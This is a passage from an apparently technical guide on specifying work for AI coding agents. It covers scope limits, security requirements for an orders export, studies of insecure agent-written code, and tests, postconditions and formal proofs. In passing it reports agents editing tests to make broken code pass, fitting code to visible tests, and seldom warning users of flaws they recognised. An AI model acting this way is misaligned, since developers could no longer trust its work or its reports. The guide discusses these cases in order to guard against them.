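  orders/                   the shared search and total functions
  the order tables and the records in them
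  any existing test

STOP AND ASK
  if the export seems to need any other change, including
  a new library or a new index on the order tables
```

With these limits, the agent can't satisfy R7 by changing the shared function or the stored refunds, so the minus sign has to go in the export code. Without the ban on changing existing tests, an agent that broke the sales report could edit the report's test to match. A script can compare the changed files with the permitted paths while the agent works, but a person still has to confirm that the edit to the order history page only adds a button.

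The limits can lead to duplicated code. If the shared search function leaves out the last day of a range, for example, the agent has to work around this in the export code, and the shop then handles dates in two places. For a single export, that takes less work than checking every report that uses the shared function. If the duplication becomes a problem, the team can write a ticket to merge the date handling. Its scope statement would permit changes to the shared function, and the ticket would list invariants for each report.

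Once customers start using the export, R1 to R7 also describe existing behaviour. The developers should keep these requirements and their tests in the repository, and include the export in the search for callers and interfaces when the next ticket affects orders. Otherwise an agent in a new conversation may treat the export as recent code that nobody depends on yet, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with its own decorators.

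## Stating security requirements

Suppose the agent puts the orders export at the web address `/export?customer=4127`, where 4127 is the customer's number. A customer who clicks the button gets the right file, and the code passes every test of R1 to R7. But if the code takes the number from the address without checking who is signed in, anyone can change 4127 to 4128 and download a stranger's orders. This violates invariant I5, which limits customers to seeing their own orders. But I5 doesn't specify where the agent should get the customer's identity or which requests a tester should try.

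Tickets tend to leave three security questions open: who may do what, which input might come from an attacker, and what the software may reveal. Real projects have got each of these wrong in code that otherwise worked, and *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) describes two cases. Home Assistant, a program for controlling a smart home, once served its error log through a route that skipped the login check, so anyone on the network could read it. A library for cleaning web text converted full-width letters to ordinary ones after removing dangerous code, not before, so an attacker could write a script in full-width letters and the library would turn it into a working one.

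*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a third case, in which an agent wrote a password check for Django, a web framework. When an account had no usable password, the code returned immediately instead of taking as long as a normal check. An attacker could time the responses and learn which usernames existed.

### Working but insecure

Zhao and colleagues built SusVibes, a set of 186 feature requests, to measure how often agents write such code. They searched open-source Python projects for changes that fixed a security flaw. For each one, they went back to the version before the fix, deleted the flawed feature and had an agent write it again. The request described what the feature should do but not the risk. They then ran the project's functional tests on each result, along with the tests that its developers had added with the fix.

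With Claude 4 Sonnet in the open-source agent SWE-agent, 57.0% of the results passed the functional tests, and 11.8% passed both those and the security tests. About four in five of the working features thus failed the security tests, and a team that ran only the functional tests would have accepted them.

Newer models do better on both measures. Compagna, writing for the security company Endor Labs in September 2026, reported scores on an extended version of the benchmark, excluding solutions that models had memorised or looked up. Claude Fable 5.1 led with 87.2% on function and 37.4% on function and security together, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 73.7% and 32.4%. More than half of Fable 5.1's working features still failed the security tests, although the prompt asked it to follow security best practices.

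These tasks are probably riskier than an ordinary ticket, because each comes from code where a human programmer had already made a security mistake. However, the tests check only for that known mistake, so a feature that passes may contain others.

### Missing requirements and faulty code

*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) distinguishes two causes of insecure code. The model either does not infer that the task requires a certain property (a specification failure) or cannot implement it (a capability failure). Adding a sentence to the specification may prevent a specification failure, while a capability failure calls for tests, a review or a stronger model.

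One way to tell them apart is to give the same model the same task with and without the missing information. BaxBench, a benchmark of 28 web backends in 14 combinations of language and framework, does this. It runs functional tests on each finished program and then attacks it. Farinha cites its published results for Claude Opus 4.5, from which the last column follows by subtraction:

| What the prompt includes about security | Works | Works and is secure | Works but is insecure |
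|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.2% | 56.1% | 30.1% |
| A reminder to follow best practices | 84.7% | 66.1% | 18.6% |
| Instructions to avoid the exact weaknesses tested | 80.9% | 68.6% | 12.3% |

Naming the weaknesses cut the share of working but insecure programs from 30% to 12% with no change to the model. Some of the drop came from programs that stopped working, but most came from programs that became secure, which suggests that their earlier flaws were specification failures. The remaining 12% look like capability failures, because the prompt listed the weaknesses to avoid.

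Models can also recognise many of the flaws they write. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) asked five models to review the security of flawed programs that they had each written. The models found the flaw in 70 of the 89 programs (78.7%). All the programs were flawed, so the test doesn't show how often the models would raise a false alarm.

Agents miss unstated security requirements partly because they don't look for them. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared two models on SusVibes tasks where both had produced a working feature. Qwen 3.5 35B, which wrote less secure code, was less than half as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to plan for the unstated security requirement or to test for it. Qwen often stopped once the functional tests passed.

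Telling an agent what type of flaw to avoid is not always enough. When Zhao and colleagues gave Claude 4 Sonnet the category of flaw that each SusVibes task tested, secure success rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. When the agent had to choose the likely categories itself, secure success reached 14.5%, but functional success fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. It picked about seven categories per task, though usually only one applied, and still missed many of the right ones. The model may not have been capable enough, or the hints may have been too vague. "Improper access control", for example, doesn't specify which users may perform which actions.

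### How vague requests lead to insecure code

A clearer description can make code safer even if it never mentions security. For *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) built CWE-BENCH-PYTHON, named after the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaws. It has 165 tasks, each calling for a single Python function in an area where programmers often make security mistakes. Every task comes in four versions of similar length, written as if by an expert, an intermediate developer, a junior programmer and a novice. None contains any security instructions. Ten models wrote the code, and an automated review compared each working function with an expert's checklist for that kind of flaw:

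| Share of working functions with the flaw | Expert | Intermediate | Junior | Novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty access control | 13.6% | 15.0% | 27.8% | 49.8% |
| Faulty handling of errors and unusual conditions | 23.1% | 26.9% | 32.7% | 58.6% |
| Weak protection, such as poor encryption | 31.9% | 32.4% | 35.5% | 38.0% |
| Injection, where input acts as a command | 31.3% | 32.6% | 27.1% | 30.8% |

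Access control and error handling depend on facts about the task. A model can't restrict a record to its owner if the request doesn't mention that records have owners. Injection flaws depend more on coding habits, such as pasting input straight into a database command, which a better task description does little to change. By this logic, specifying whose orders belong in the export should help with access control, but clarifying the date range won't protect the file from malicious text.

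The novice versions contain contradictions as well as gaps, so the sharp rise in the last column isn't due to vagueness alone. How well the prompts fit their levels is also in some doubt. The paper reports strong agreement among the people who checked this, but a note under the table describes the figures as placeholders.

Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios*, tested eight models on 2,700 cases in nine languages. The cases covered ambiguous requirements, missing details about where the software would run, and requests that conflicted with good security practice, such as one to turn off certificate checks. Reviewers found vulnerabilities in 66% of the programs written from ambiguous requirements and 52% of those written from conflicting ones. The scenarios used different tasks, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect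 of ambiguity. A fairer test added security guidance to the same tasks, which cut the vulnerability rate by 37% to 45%, depending on the model.

### From data, users and exposure to requirements

A team can find most of the security requirements for a feature by listing the data it handles, the people who can reach it and the places it is exposed to. Farinha's security manual applies a similar method to whole applications. An organisation rates each application on its exposure, the sensitivity of its data and the impact of a failure. These ratings place the application at one of three levels, and the manual lists the levels at which each requirement applies.

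For a single ticket, a table is enough:

| What to list | Orders export | Questions that follow |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Order ids, dates, statuses and totals, which reveal what a customer buys and spends | Who may read a file? Could an error message reveal any of it? |
| Users | Customers, support staff, and anyone on the internet who finds the web address | May support staff export a customer's orders? What does a stranger see? |
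| Exposure | Anyone can send a request to a public web address, and the finished file opens in a spreadsheet program outside the shop. | Which parts of a request could someone forge? Could anything in the file harm the person who opens it? |

The developer can answer most of these questions but should ask the support staff whether they need access to the export. If they don't, because they can already look up orders in another tool, the requirement is that only customers may use the export. An agent that adds a staff option would then violate the requirement, even if the option seems helpful.

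The web framework may already provide some of the protection. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had the two agents build the same web application from prompts that specified the features but not the security. They ran 33 attacks on each result and concluded that the headline scores mostly reflected the framework. The shop's framework defaults are worth checking before writing security requirements, but a framework has no built-in rule for which orders belong to whom.

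### Reminders, mechanisms and specific requirements

Security instructions come in three common forms, which leave different decisions to the agent:

| Form | Example | What the agent still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | Follow security best practices. | Which risks apply and how to deal with them |
| Named mechanism | Use secure session cookies and hash passwords with bcrypt. | Whether the mechanism belongs in this feature and whether it is enough |
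| Task-specific requirement | The file contains only the signed-in customer's orders. | How to implement it |

A general security reminder takes almost no effort to write, and in the BaxBench results it accounted for 10 of the 12.5 points that the full list of weaknesses added to secure success. It is therefore sensible to include one in a team's standing instructions. However, the reminder doesn't give an agent any facts about the task, and nobody can check whether the agent has obeyed it.

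Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, tested a paragraph made up mostly of named mechanisms. Claude Code and Codex each built 100 web applications twice, once from the plain specification and once with the paragraph added. It asked for protected database queries, hashed passwords, secure cookies and several other measures. Automated scanners then examined all 400 applications:

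| Measure | Without the paragraph | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per application, Claude Code | 20.15 | 13.18 |
| Findings per application, Codex | 20.04 | 13.84 |
| Declared dependencies per application, Claude Code | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Declared dependencies per application, Codex | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| High-severity findings in the applications' own code, in total | 103 | 54 |
| High-severity warnings about dependencies, in total | 198 | 344 |

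After adjustment for tool, language and complexity, findings fell by 35%. Most of the drop was in findings about missing security headers, cookie settings and similar defaults. The findings are scanner reports, not confirmed vulnerabilities. The study checked only that the applications started, so it doesn't show whether the paragraph made them work less well.

Adding the security paragraph about doubled the number of dependencies, the outside packages that an application installs, because the agents treated the mechanisms it named as features to build. One specification asked only for a page that greets visitors by name, but the paragraph still told the agent to hash passwords. Among Node.js applications whose specifications mentioned no users or accounts, 36 of 38 included a login or session package with the paragraph, compared with 17 of 38 without it.

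The number of warnings per dependency did not rise, so the extra packages were no worse than the others, but somebody has to keep them up to date. The choice of package also mattered. Among the Node.js applications that added password hashing, session storage or a database driver under the security paragraph, the 67 that used at least one of three particular packages averaged 5.1 high-severity warnings each, while the 12 that used only alternatives had none. Andročec noticed this after the fact, and 12 is a small group, but the pattern supports the advice to name approved libraries and to ask only for protections that suit the application's users.

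Farinha tested requirements selected for each task. The agent sent the task description to a server, which searched the manual and returned the matching requirements without any code. On 59 short Python tasks from DualGauge, a benchmark in which a language model judges the results of hidden tests, Claude Code wrote one program with the server and one without:

| Tasks that passed | Without requirements | With requirements |
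|---|---|---|
| All security tests | 26 (44.1%) | 46 (78.0%) |
| All functional tests | 25 (42.4%) | 20 (33.9%) |
| Both | 12 (20.3%) | 18 (30.5%) |

The security gain is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the gain in tasks that passed everything could be (p = 0.109). The first row also overstates the benefit of the requirements, because code can pass a security test without working. In two tasks, the code didn't run as the tests required, but the judge still passed it on every security test. Farinha had also refined the instructions on 33 of the 59 tasks before the final run.

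BaxBench attacks real programs and doesn't rely on a judge. Farinha ran its 28 scenarios three times, once with a direct call to Claude Opus 4.5 and twice with Claude Code in different web frameworks. Among working programs, the secure share rose from 65% to 86% in the direct run, and from 70% to 83% and 75% to 84% with the agent. Adding up the programs from all three runs gives a less flattering picture:

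| What the prompt includes about security | Works and is secure | Works but is insecure | Fails functional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51 | 22 | 11 |
| Requirements from the manual | 49 | 9 | 26 |
| Instructions to avoid the exact weaknesses tested | 58 | 9 | 17 |

The manual's requirements reduced the number of insecure programs by 13, but 15 more programs failed their functional tests, partly because those tests used values the task didn't state, such as a five-character password. None of the three runs showed a significant change in how many programs were both working and secure. A team might still accept this trade, because it will notice a program that doesn't work much sooner than one that leaks data.

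A long catalogue can also miss the risk that matters. In one scenario, the server returned 41 requirements, but none covered text patterns that an attacker's input can cause to run almost forever. The program did not withstand that attack, while the version written with instructions about that exact weakness did. In most of the DualGauge sessions, the server's answer was so long that the agent saved it to a file and read only part of it. Both problems are reasons to prefer a short list that somebody has written for the specific feature.

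### Why the results differ

Blain and Noiseux found much less benefit from security instructions. They gave 50 prompts to five models, with and without instructions to follow best practices and to guard against integer overflow, which happens when a number grows too large for its storage. The share of vulnerable programs fell from 64.8% to 60.8%, a drop of ten programs out of 250. Mistral Large improved by 12 points, and Llama 3.3 got 2 points worse. Authentication and cryptography improved a little, but memory allocation hardly changed, even though the instructions mentioned overflow.

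Much of the contrast with Andročec's result may arise because Blain and Noiseux counted programs with at least one flaw, while Andročec counted findings. An application that goes from 20 findings to 13 improves by 35% on Andročec's measure, but Blain and Noiseux would still count it as one flawed program.

The two studies also covered different kinds of flaws. An agent can set a web application's headers and cookies once, and a list of mechanisms reminds it to do so. Safe memory allocation in C requires a correct calculation each time the program reserves memory, and an agent can easily fail to apply a general instruction at one of those places. The models in *Broken by Default* were also older and answered in a single step, whereas Andročec's agents could install packages and run their code. Blain and Noiseux, who founded Cobalt AI, used their company's tool to find the flaws. It proved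 90 of the 162 flaws in the original programs and matched the other 72 to known patterns, so some of those 72 might be harmless.

SusVibes also differs in that its agents add features to existing projects. Andročec argues that security instructions help most when an agent builds an application from scratch and chooses all its defaults. In an existing project, earlier developers have already made those choices, and the remaining risks are in the logic of the new feature. This explanation is untested, because no study has varied the type of flaw, the model and the age of the project one at a time. If it is right, the shop should expect little from a general paragraph about security, because its export is an addition to existing software.

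### Insecure code nearby

The existing code in a project also influences what an agent writes. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks in repositories that differed only in how secure the other code was. In one experiment, three agents added a web application to a project that already contained similar but unrelated ones. Compared with having no other applications in the project, insecure ones lowered the share of new applications that both worked and were secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4.

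The effect was far larger when the agent had to read the surrounding code to complete the task. In the other experiment, five agents filled in missing code in real C and C++ projects, where similar code elsewhere either included the necessary safety check or left it out. On average, secure results were 35.4 percentage points less common when the similar code left out the check. For GPT-5.6 Sol, they fell from 91% to 42%. The experiment had only 20 pairs of tasks, and the typical effect is probably smaller because every task was chosen from a project that contained a close match to copy.

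Instructions changed the size of the gap but never closed it:

| Instruction | Gap between secure and insecure projects, across the five agents |
|---|---|
| Follow the project's structure and style | 39 to 55 points |
| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Avoid copying bugs, or follow security best practices | 11 to 32 points |

"Follow the existing style" is one of the most common lines in a team's standing instructions, but here it made results worse wherever the existing style was unsafe. In the web experiment, the warning about bugs also made agents less likely to copy good examples.

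When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents whether their vulnerable code contained any bugs, the agents found the flaw in 69.9% of cases. They pointed to similar vulnerable code in 76.5% of cases when asked why they had written it that way. Yet the agents had rarely warned the user when they finished. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11.8% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A separate request to review the code is therefore worthwhile even if the agent has reported success.

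Naming an example for the agent to follow also helps. Suppose the shop's sales report can fetch any customer's orders, which is safe because only staff can open it. An agent that followed this example would build an export that lets customers download each other's orders. The specification can instead point to the order history page, which already limits the search to the signed-in customer's orders. If that page has a flaw, the team should fix it first under a separate ticket, since that fix is outside the export's stated scope.

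### Security requirements for the orders export

The export needs three access requirements. The file must contain only the signed-in customer's orders, even if someone changes the number in the web address. A person who isn't signed in must get no file, and the response must not reveal whether a particular customer exists. The finished file must have the same protection as the request. If the agent saved it in a public folder and sent the customer a link, anyone with the link could read it, much as anyone on the network could read Home Assistant's error log.

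The spreadsheet program creates a different risk. According to MITRE, which maintains the CWE catalogue, such programs treat an entry beginning with an equals sign as a formula, and their formulas can often open links or reach the computer's command line. An attacker who gets a formula into an exported file can use it to attack whoever opens the file or to send its contents elsewhere. *CSV Injection*, a guide from the security non-profit OWASP, recommends that no cell begin with an equals sign, a plus, a minus, an at sign, a tab or a carriage return. Alternatively, it suggests starting every cell with a single quote so that the program reads the contents as text.

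Either remedy would break R7. A refund of $40 has to appear as −40, which begins with a minus sign. If the agent puts a quote in front of the number, the spreadsheet program treats it as text and leaves it out of sums. A customer with one order for $100 and one refund of $40 would see a total of $100 instead of $60. With a quote in front of every cell, the total would be zero.

An agent told only to avoid common vulnerabilities might apply the remedy to the totals, skip it or find a compromise, and any of these would look reasonable in a review. Security guidance is also least reliable in conflicts like this. Ma and colleagues found that in scenarios where function and security conflicted, up to 19% of programs were secure without the guidance but insecure with it.

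The conflict disappears once the developers consider where each value comes from. The shop calculates the totals itself, so a total can't contain a formula as long as the export writes it as a plain number. The remedy is only needed for columns that might contain text from outside. Today there are none, because the shop also creates the order ids and statuses. That would change if it began importing orders from a marketplace with their original ids, or added a column for delivery notes. The requirement therefore covers every column except the date and the total, including any that the shop adds later:

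| No. | Requirement |
|---|---|
| R8 | The file shall contain only orders that belong to the signed-in customer, whatever customer or order number the request contains. |
| R9 | If a person who is not signed in as a customer requests an export, then the shop shall return no file and shall give the same response whether or not the customer named in the request exists. |
| R10 | The shop shall let only the customer who requested a file download it. |
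| R11 | In every column except date and total, the shop shall enclose each value in double quotes, double any double quotes inside it, and put a single quote in front of a value that begins with =, +, -, @, a tab or a carriage return. |
| R12 | The shop shall write each total as a plain number, with a hyphen in front if it is negative and no quotes. |

R8 to R10 describe results and leave the mechanism to the agent, because the shop's existing sign-in code should already provide one. R11 has to name a mechanism, since "the file shall be safe to open" would leave the agent to choose between the same bad options. The double quotes in R11 stop an attacker from using a comma to start a new cell in the middle of a value.

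R11 reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Y-Security's *Testing for CSV Injection* (2026) warns that Excel may strip the added characters when someone saves and reopens the file, which can make a formula active. If the shop ever imports order ids, it would be safer to accept only ids made of letters and digits, so that no formula reaches the export.

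## Turning acceptance criteria into tests and formal conditions

One acceptance criterion for the orders export is that a range without orders gives a file with only the header line. A person can check that by hand once, but an agent may edit the export dozens of times, and nobody will repeat the check after every edit. The developers therefore turn each criterion into something a computer can run. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses that title for the work of translating what a user informally wants into checkable specifications, which range from single tests to complete formal descriptions. Five kinds of check cover most of that range:

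| Check | What someone writes | Who can review it | What it rules out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example test | One input and its correct output | Anyone who knows the right answer | Programs that fail on that input | Minutes |
| Boundary test | Inputs just inside and just outside a limit | Anyone who knows the limit | Programs that put the limit in the wrong place | Minutes per limit |
| Property-based test | A rule, and a generator of random inputs | A developer | Programs that break the rule on an input the tool tries | About an hour |
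| Executable postcondition | Code that checks the output after each run | A developer | Wrong output on any run that includes the check | About an hour, plus computing time on each run |
| Machine-checked proof | A formal specification, and hints for the verifier | A specialist | Programs that break the specification on any possible input | Days without AI, much less with it |

The times are rough guesses for a feature the size of the export.

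### Example and boundary tests

A single requirement often needs several tests. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, has an agent split each task description into separately testable clauses, typically 15 to 60, and note which ones the existing tests cover. R5, the requirement about invalid date ranges, needs at least two tests, one with the end date before the start date and one with a range that is too long. Each test must check that no file arrives and that the message states the rule that was broken.

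An example test for the last day of a range might look like this in simplified Python:

```
def test_order_on_last_day_is_in_file():
    customer = new_customer()
    order = place_order(customer, "2026-03-31 12:00 UTC")
    file = export(customer, "2026-03-01", "2026-03-31")
    assert ids(file) == [order.id]
```

Few support staff read Python, but they can review the Given-When-Then scenario behind the test. The test by itself rules out few incorrect programs. A program that ignored the dates and always returned the customer's latest order would pass, and agents sometimes fit their code to the tests they can see.

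Boundary tests are almost as cheap and catch more. For an export of March 2026, four orders are enough to check both ends of the range:

| Order placed (UTC) | In the file? |
|---|---|
| 28 February, 23:59:59 | No |
| 1 March, 00:00:00 | Yes |
| 31 March, 23:59:59 | Yes |
| 1 April, 00:00:00 | No |

A program that drops the last day leaves out the third order. The same four orders also reveal a wrong time zone. A program that counts days in New York time leaves out the second order, and one that uses Paris time includes the first and leaves out the third.

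### Property-based tests

Example and boundary tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. For a *property-based test*, a developer writes a rule that must hold for every input, and a tool such as Hypothesis generates random inputs to look for one that breaks it. If it finds one, it *shrinks* the input by removing whatever isn't needed to cause the failure. A failing input with 40 orders and a ten-month range might shrink to one order at noon on the last day.

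*TestJack* recommends comparing the results with those of a trusted program or, if there isn't one, checking them against rules drawn from the specification. The shop has no second export to compare with, but some rules can be checked without knowing what the correct file contains. For example, exporting 1 to 15 March and then 16 to 31 March must give the same rows as exporting the whole month. A program that drops the last day of every range breaks this rule, because the orders of 15 March are in the file for the whole month but in neither of the halves. A program that uses New York time or always returns an empty file still passes, because it makes the same mistake in all three files.

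Random inputs can also miss a narrow target. Suppose a test runs 100 times and each run creates five orders at random moments in a 365-day year. The probability that none of the 500 orders falls on the last day of the range in its run is

(364/365)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.25

The test would miss a last-day mistake about one time in four. The developer can avoid this by having the generator place some orders near the boundaries.

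### Postconditions for the orders export

An *executable postcondition* is code that runs right after the program and checks what it produced. It works with any input, so the developers can use it in every test, and the shop can leave it on for real customers.

The developers might start with the condition "Every row belongs to this customer". It would catch the most serious fault, a leak of somebody else's orders. But an empty file satisfies it, because a file without rows has no row that belongs to the wrong person. A better condition is "The ids in the file are exactly the ids of this customer's orders in the range", which rules out both leaks and omissions:

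```
expected = [o.id for o in all_orders
            if o.customer == customer
            and midnight_utc(start) <= o.placed_at
            and o.placed_at < midnight_utc(end + one_day)]

assert sorted(ids(file)) == sorted(expected)
```

The check sorts both lists because the requirements allow the rows to appear in any sequence. Comparing lists instead of sets also catches a program that repeats an order. The check reads every stored order itself because the export may use the shop's shared search function. If that function dropped the last day and the check used it too, the two lists would still match, hiding the mistake. Reading every order is slow, so the shop might run the check only in tests and on a sample of real exports.

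To compare the two conditions, suppose the developers have an agent break a correct export in 20 different ways. They run each broken version on data that triggers its fault, and count how many versions each condition rejects:

| Fault | Programs | Rejected by "every row belongs to this customer" | Rejected by "exactly the ids" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes another customer's orders | 8 | 8 | 8 |
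| Leaves out some of the customer's orders | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Includes the customer's orders from outside the range | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Repeats an order | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Shows a refund with a positive total | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 8 | 19 |

A specification's *completeness* can be measured by the share of faulty programs it rejects, which is 8/20 = 40% for the first condition and 19/20 = 95% for the second. A specification is *sound* if it never rejects correct behaviour, and both conditions are sound. "The file has at least one row" would be unsound, because a range without orders should give only a header line. Requiring the newest order first would also be unsound, because it would reject a correct program that lists the oldest first.

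Neither measure means much alone, because a condition can be perfectly sound by accepting everything or perfectly complete by rejecting everything. Completeness also depends on which faults the developers try, so 95% is not the probability of catching the agent's next mistake. If all 20 programs had leaked orders, the first condition would have scored 100%. The program that survived is more useful than the score, because it prompts the developers to add a condition on refund totals.

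Lahiri describes a way to measure a specification's soundness and completeness before any program exists, using tests with known correct outputs. The specification is sound if it accepts all of these outputs, and its completeness is the share of deliberately altered outputs that it rejects. For the export, a developer could alter a correct file by deleting a row, copying one in from another customer or changing a minus sign.

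This method has caught an error that experts missed. GPT-4 wrote a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and none to appear twice, and expert reviewers rated it "strong". But like the first condition for the export, it accepts an empty result. The corrected version also requires the result to contain every element that is in both lists.

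### How well models write postconditions

Early models could write postconditions that found real bugs. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2024), Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues tested such postconditions on Defects4J, a collection of past bugs from large Java projects. According to Lahiri, the postconditions caught one in eight of the bugs, including some missed by Daikon, an older tool that infers rules by observing a running program.

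Zhang, Wang and Zhai (2025), in *Breaking the Myth*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Spec, for the same job with about 1,500 examples. On Defects4J, its postconditions were correct for 43.0% of the functions and exposed about 11% of the bugs, roughly as many as GPT-4o's did. In one example, a function puts a piece of text into a web page's tooltip, and an earlier method produced the condition that the result contains the text. This condition accepts a program that fails to replace special characters such as "<" with their safe codes. It also rejects correct output when the text contains such a character, because the result no longer contains the original text.

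Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *CodeSpecBench*, asked 15 models to write preconditions and postconditions for 2,494 short programming problems and for the 500 real issues in SWE-bench Verified. A specification passed only if it accepted every correct behaviour tested and rejected every incorrect one. These are the results of the three models that did best on either set:

| | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
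|---|---|---|---|
| Short problems: accepts all correct behaviour | 82.0% | 88.1% | 85.0% |
| Short problems: rejects all incorrect behaviour | 59.7% | 52.8% | 46.0% |
| Short problems: both | 47.0% | 46.2% | 40.5% |
| Real issues: accepts all correct behaviour | 19.6% | 30.8% | 37.4% |
| Real issues: rejects all incorrect behaviour | 45.8% | 53.0% | 57.2% |
| Real issues: both | 9.6% | 18.2% | 20.2% |

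On short problems, the specifications were mostly too loose, like the first condition for the export. On real issues, they more often rejected correct behaviour. Many failed because the model misjudged how the function depended on other code, or wrote a condition that fitted only one way of implementing it. The completeness figures for real issues are probably too high, because they come from about three tests per issue on the unfixed code, and a faulty condition that rejects almost everything passes those easily.

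Writing a correct specification was much harder for these models than fixing the bug. In a separate comparison, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote a valid specification for 21.0% of the real issues but could fix 77.2% of them. Some of that gap may exist because the model had seen fixes in training, which help it repair the code but don't include a postcondition. The models date from 2025. By September 2026, Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5 as fixing 97% of the same issues, so newer models may well write better specifications too.

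Preconditions and postconditions written by models need to be tested too. Prasetya (2026) concludes in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* that a good test suite could make them much more reliable. Before relying on an agent's postcondition, the shop's developers should run it on files that support staff have confirmed are correct and on a few that the developers have deliberately corrupted.

### Machine-checked proof

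A postcondition checked at run time catches wrong output only when a run produces it, whereas a proof covers every possible input. In Dafny, a language designed for such proofs, a developer writes code with its preconditions and postconditions, and a verifier tries to prove that the code satisfies them. The verifier often needs extra annotations, such as loop invariants, which are conditions that hold each time a loop repeats. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) reports that Amazon has used Dafny to verify its cloud service's authorization code and Intel has used it for encryption libraries, but that writing the annotations remains the main bottleneck.

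AI has removed much of this work for small programs. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together wrote annotations that let Dafny verify 98.2% of 110 moderately complex programs, after two attempts on average. Lahiri also reports results on larger code. The VeriStruct system verified nearly all the functions in 11 data-structure modules, including hash maps and B-trees. Another system, 3DGen, turned the prose of internet standards into formal specifications for 20 network formats, and a compiler then generated provably correct code for reading those formats.

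Concurrent systems remain difficult. *Specula* (2026) has agents write a formal model of such a system from its code, search the model for broken invariants and reproduce the bugs in the real software. An agent can draft a good formal model in seconds, but frontier LLMs still cannot write a precise and comprehensive one without a process to guide them.

Proof still needs a complete specification. *SpecAgent* (2026) points out that successful verification shows only that the program and the specification are consistent. If the specification were "Every row belongs to this customer", Dafny would accept an export that always returned an empty file. *AfterVibe* cites research in which specifications that passed Dafny's verifier often had the wrong meaning. Comparing several formal translations of a requirement, as Hall and Eiers did, exposes ambiguous wording but not a mistake that all the translations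 share.

A quick way to find an incomplete specification is to try to verify a useless program against it. *AxDafny* (2026) did this with 250 specifications of competition problems. No unfinished program passed the verifier, nor did any program that returned a constant or empty result in the 234 cases where the researchers could run that check. A model that compared the specifications with the original problems still found 14 that did not match. Tests can also find such mismatches. In the study of 110 Dafny programs, the test suites exposed every defect in the specifications, though some needed additional tests designed to fail.

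*Escaping the Quicksand* (2026) recommends specifications that support both testing and proof, so that a team can begin with tests and attempt a proof only if it needs more assurance. The shop can stop at the postcondition, because a proof about the order-selection code would not cover the database, the sign-in system or the customer's spreadsheet program, which account for much of the remaining risk.

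### Tests for bug reports

For a bug report, the most useful check is a test that fails before the fix and passes after it. The failure shows that the test detects the bug, and the pass shows that the fix removes it. *ReProAgent* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the web framework Django, which can attach tags to the messages it displays. When Django stored and reloaded a message whose tags were an empty string, the string became `None`, Python's value for "nothing", which caused an error on a page that searched the tags. The paper's agent wrote a test that stores and reloads such a message and checks that the tags are still an empty string.

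SWT-Bench Verified measures how often agents can write such tests from the issue alone. With GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues' system succeeded on 70.3% of issues at an average cost of $0.14 each, compared with 62.4% for OpenHands. LogicStar's *SWT-Bench Verified* (2025) reports 84% for the company's own system. But success can vary between runs. On Microsoft's *Test Generation* benchmark, which uses the company's AL programming language, GitHub Copilot with Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 60.4% of attempts but solved only 37.6% of tasks in all five runs.

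*A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 failed tests from two systems. Most failures came from mechanical problems, such as a missing test or a wrong file path, or from faults in the test code, such as unsuitable inputs or an assertion about the wrong thing. In others, the model had misunderstood the requirement. Adding guidance about the type of failure to the issue improved the test in 7 of 11 trials. A test can fail on the old code for reasons unrelated to the bug, so a developer should read the error message before concluding that the test reproduces it.

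Even a test that fails before the correct fix and passes after it may be too weak to guide a repair. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) illustrates this with a bug in SymPy, a mathematics library, which left out the brackets around some denominators when it printed a formula. The correct fix repairs the check that decides when to add brackets. A plausible but wrong fix leaves that check alone and rewrites the formula so that it no longer triggers the bug. The study compares three tests of the two fixes, then reports how each type of test affected an agent's success across many bugs:

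| Type of test | What the SymPy test requires | Correct fix | Wrong fix | Effect on bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | The exact printed formula in two cases | Passes | Fails | +8.5 points |
| Lax | Anything except the known wrong formula | Passes | Passes | None |
| Misaligned | The formula that the wrong fix prints | Fails | Passes | −3.6 points |

To separate rigorous tests from lax ones, the researchers had a model write incorrect fixes and counted how many passed each test. This is the same measurement as the one with the 20 faulty exports. A developer can quickly check an agent's test in the same way by asking for a wrong fix that still passes.

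Even imperfect tests can help a team choose among fixes. In the original *SWT-Bench* (2024) study, discarding fixes that failed generated tests doubled the share of correct fixes.

### What agents leave untested

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) includes 90 tasks in which agents write tests for working code. The tests had to pass on that code and fail on a version in which the relevant part did nothing. A model also compared each set of tests with a list of cases that expert engineers considered necessary. The best agent, GPT-5.4 in Codex, met all the criteria in 44.4% of attempts.

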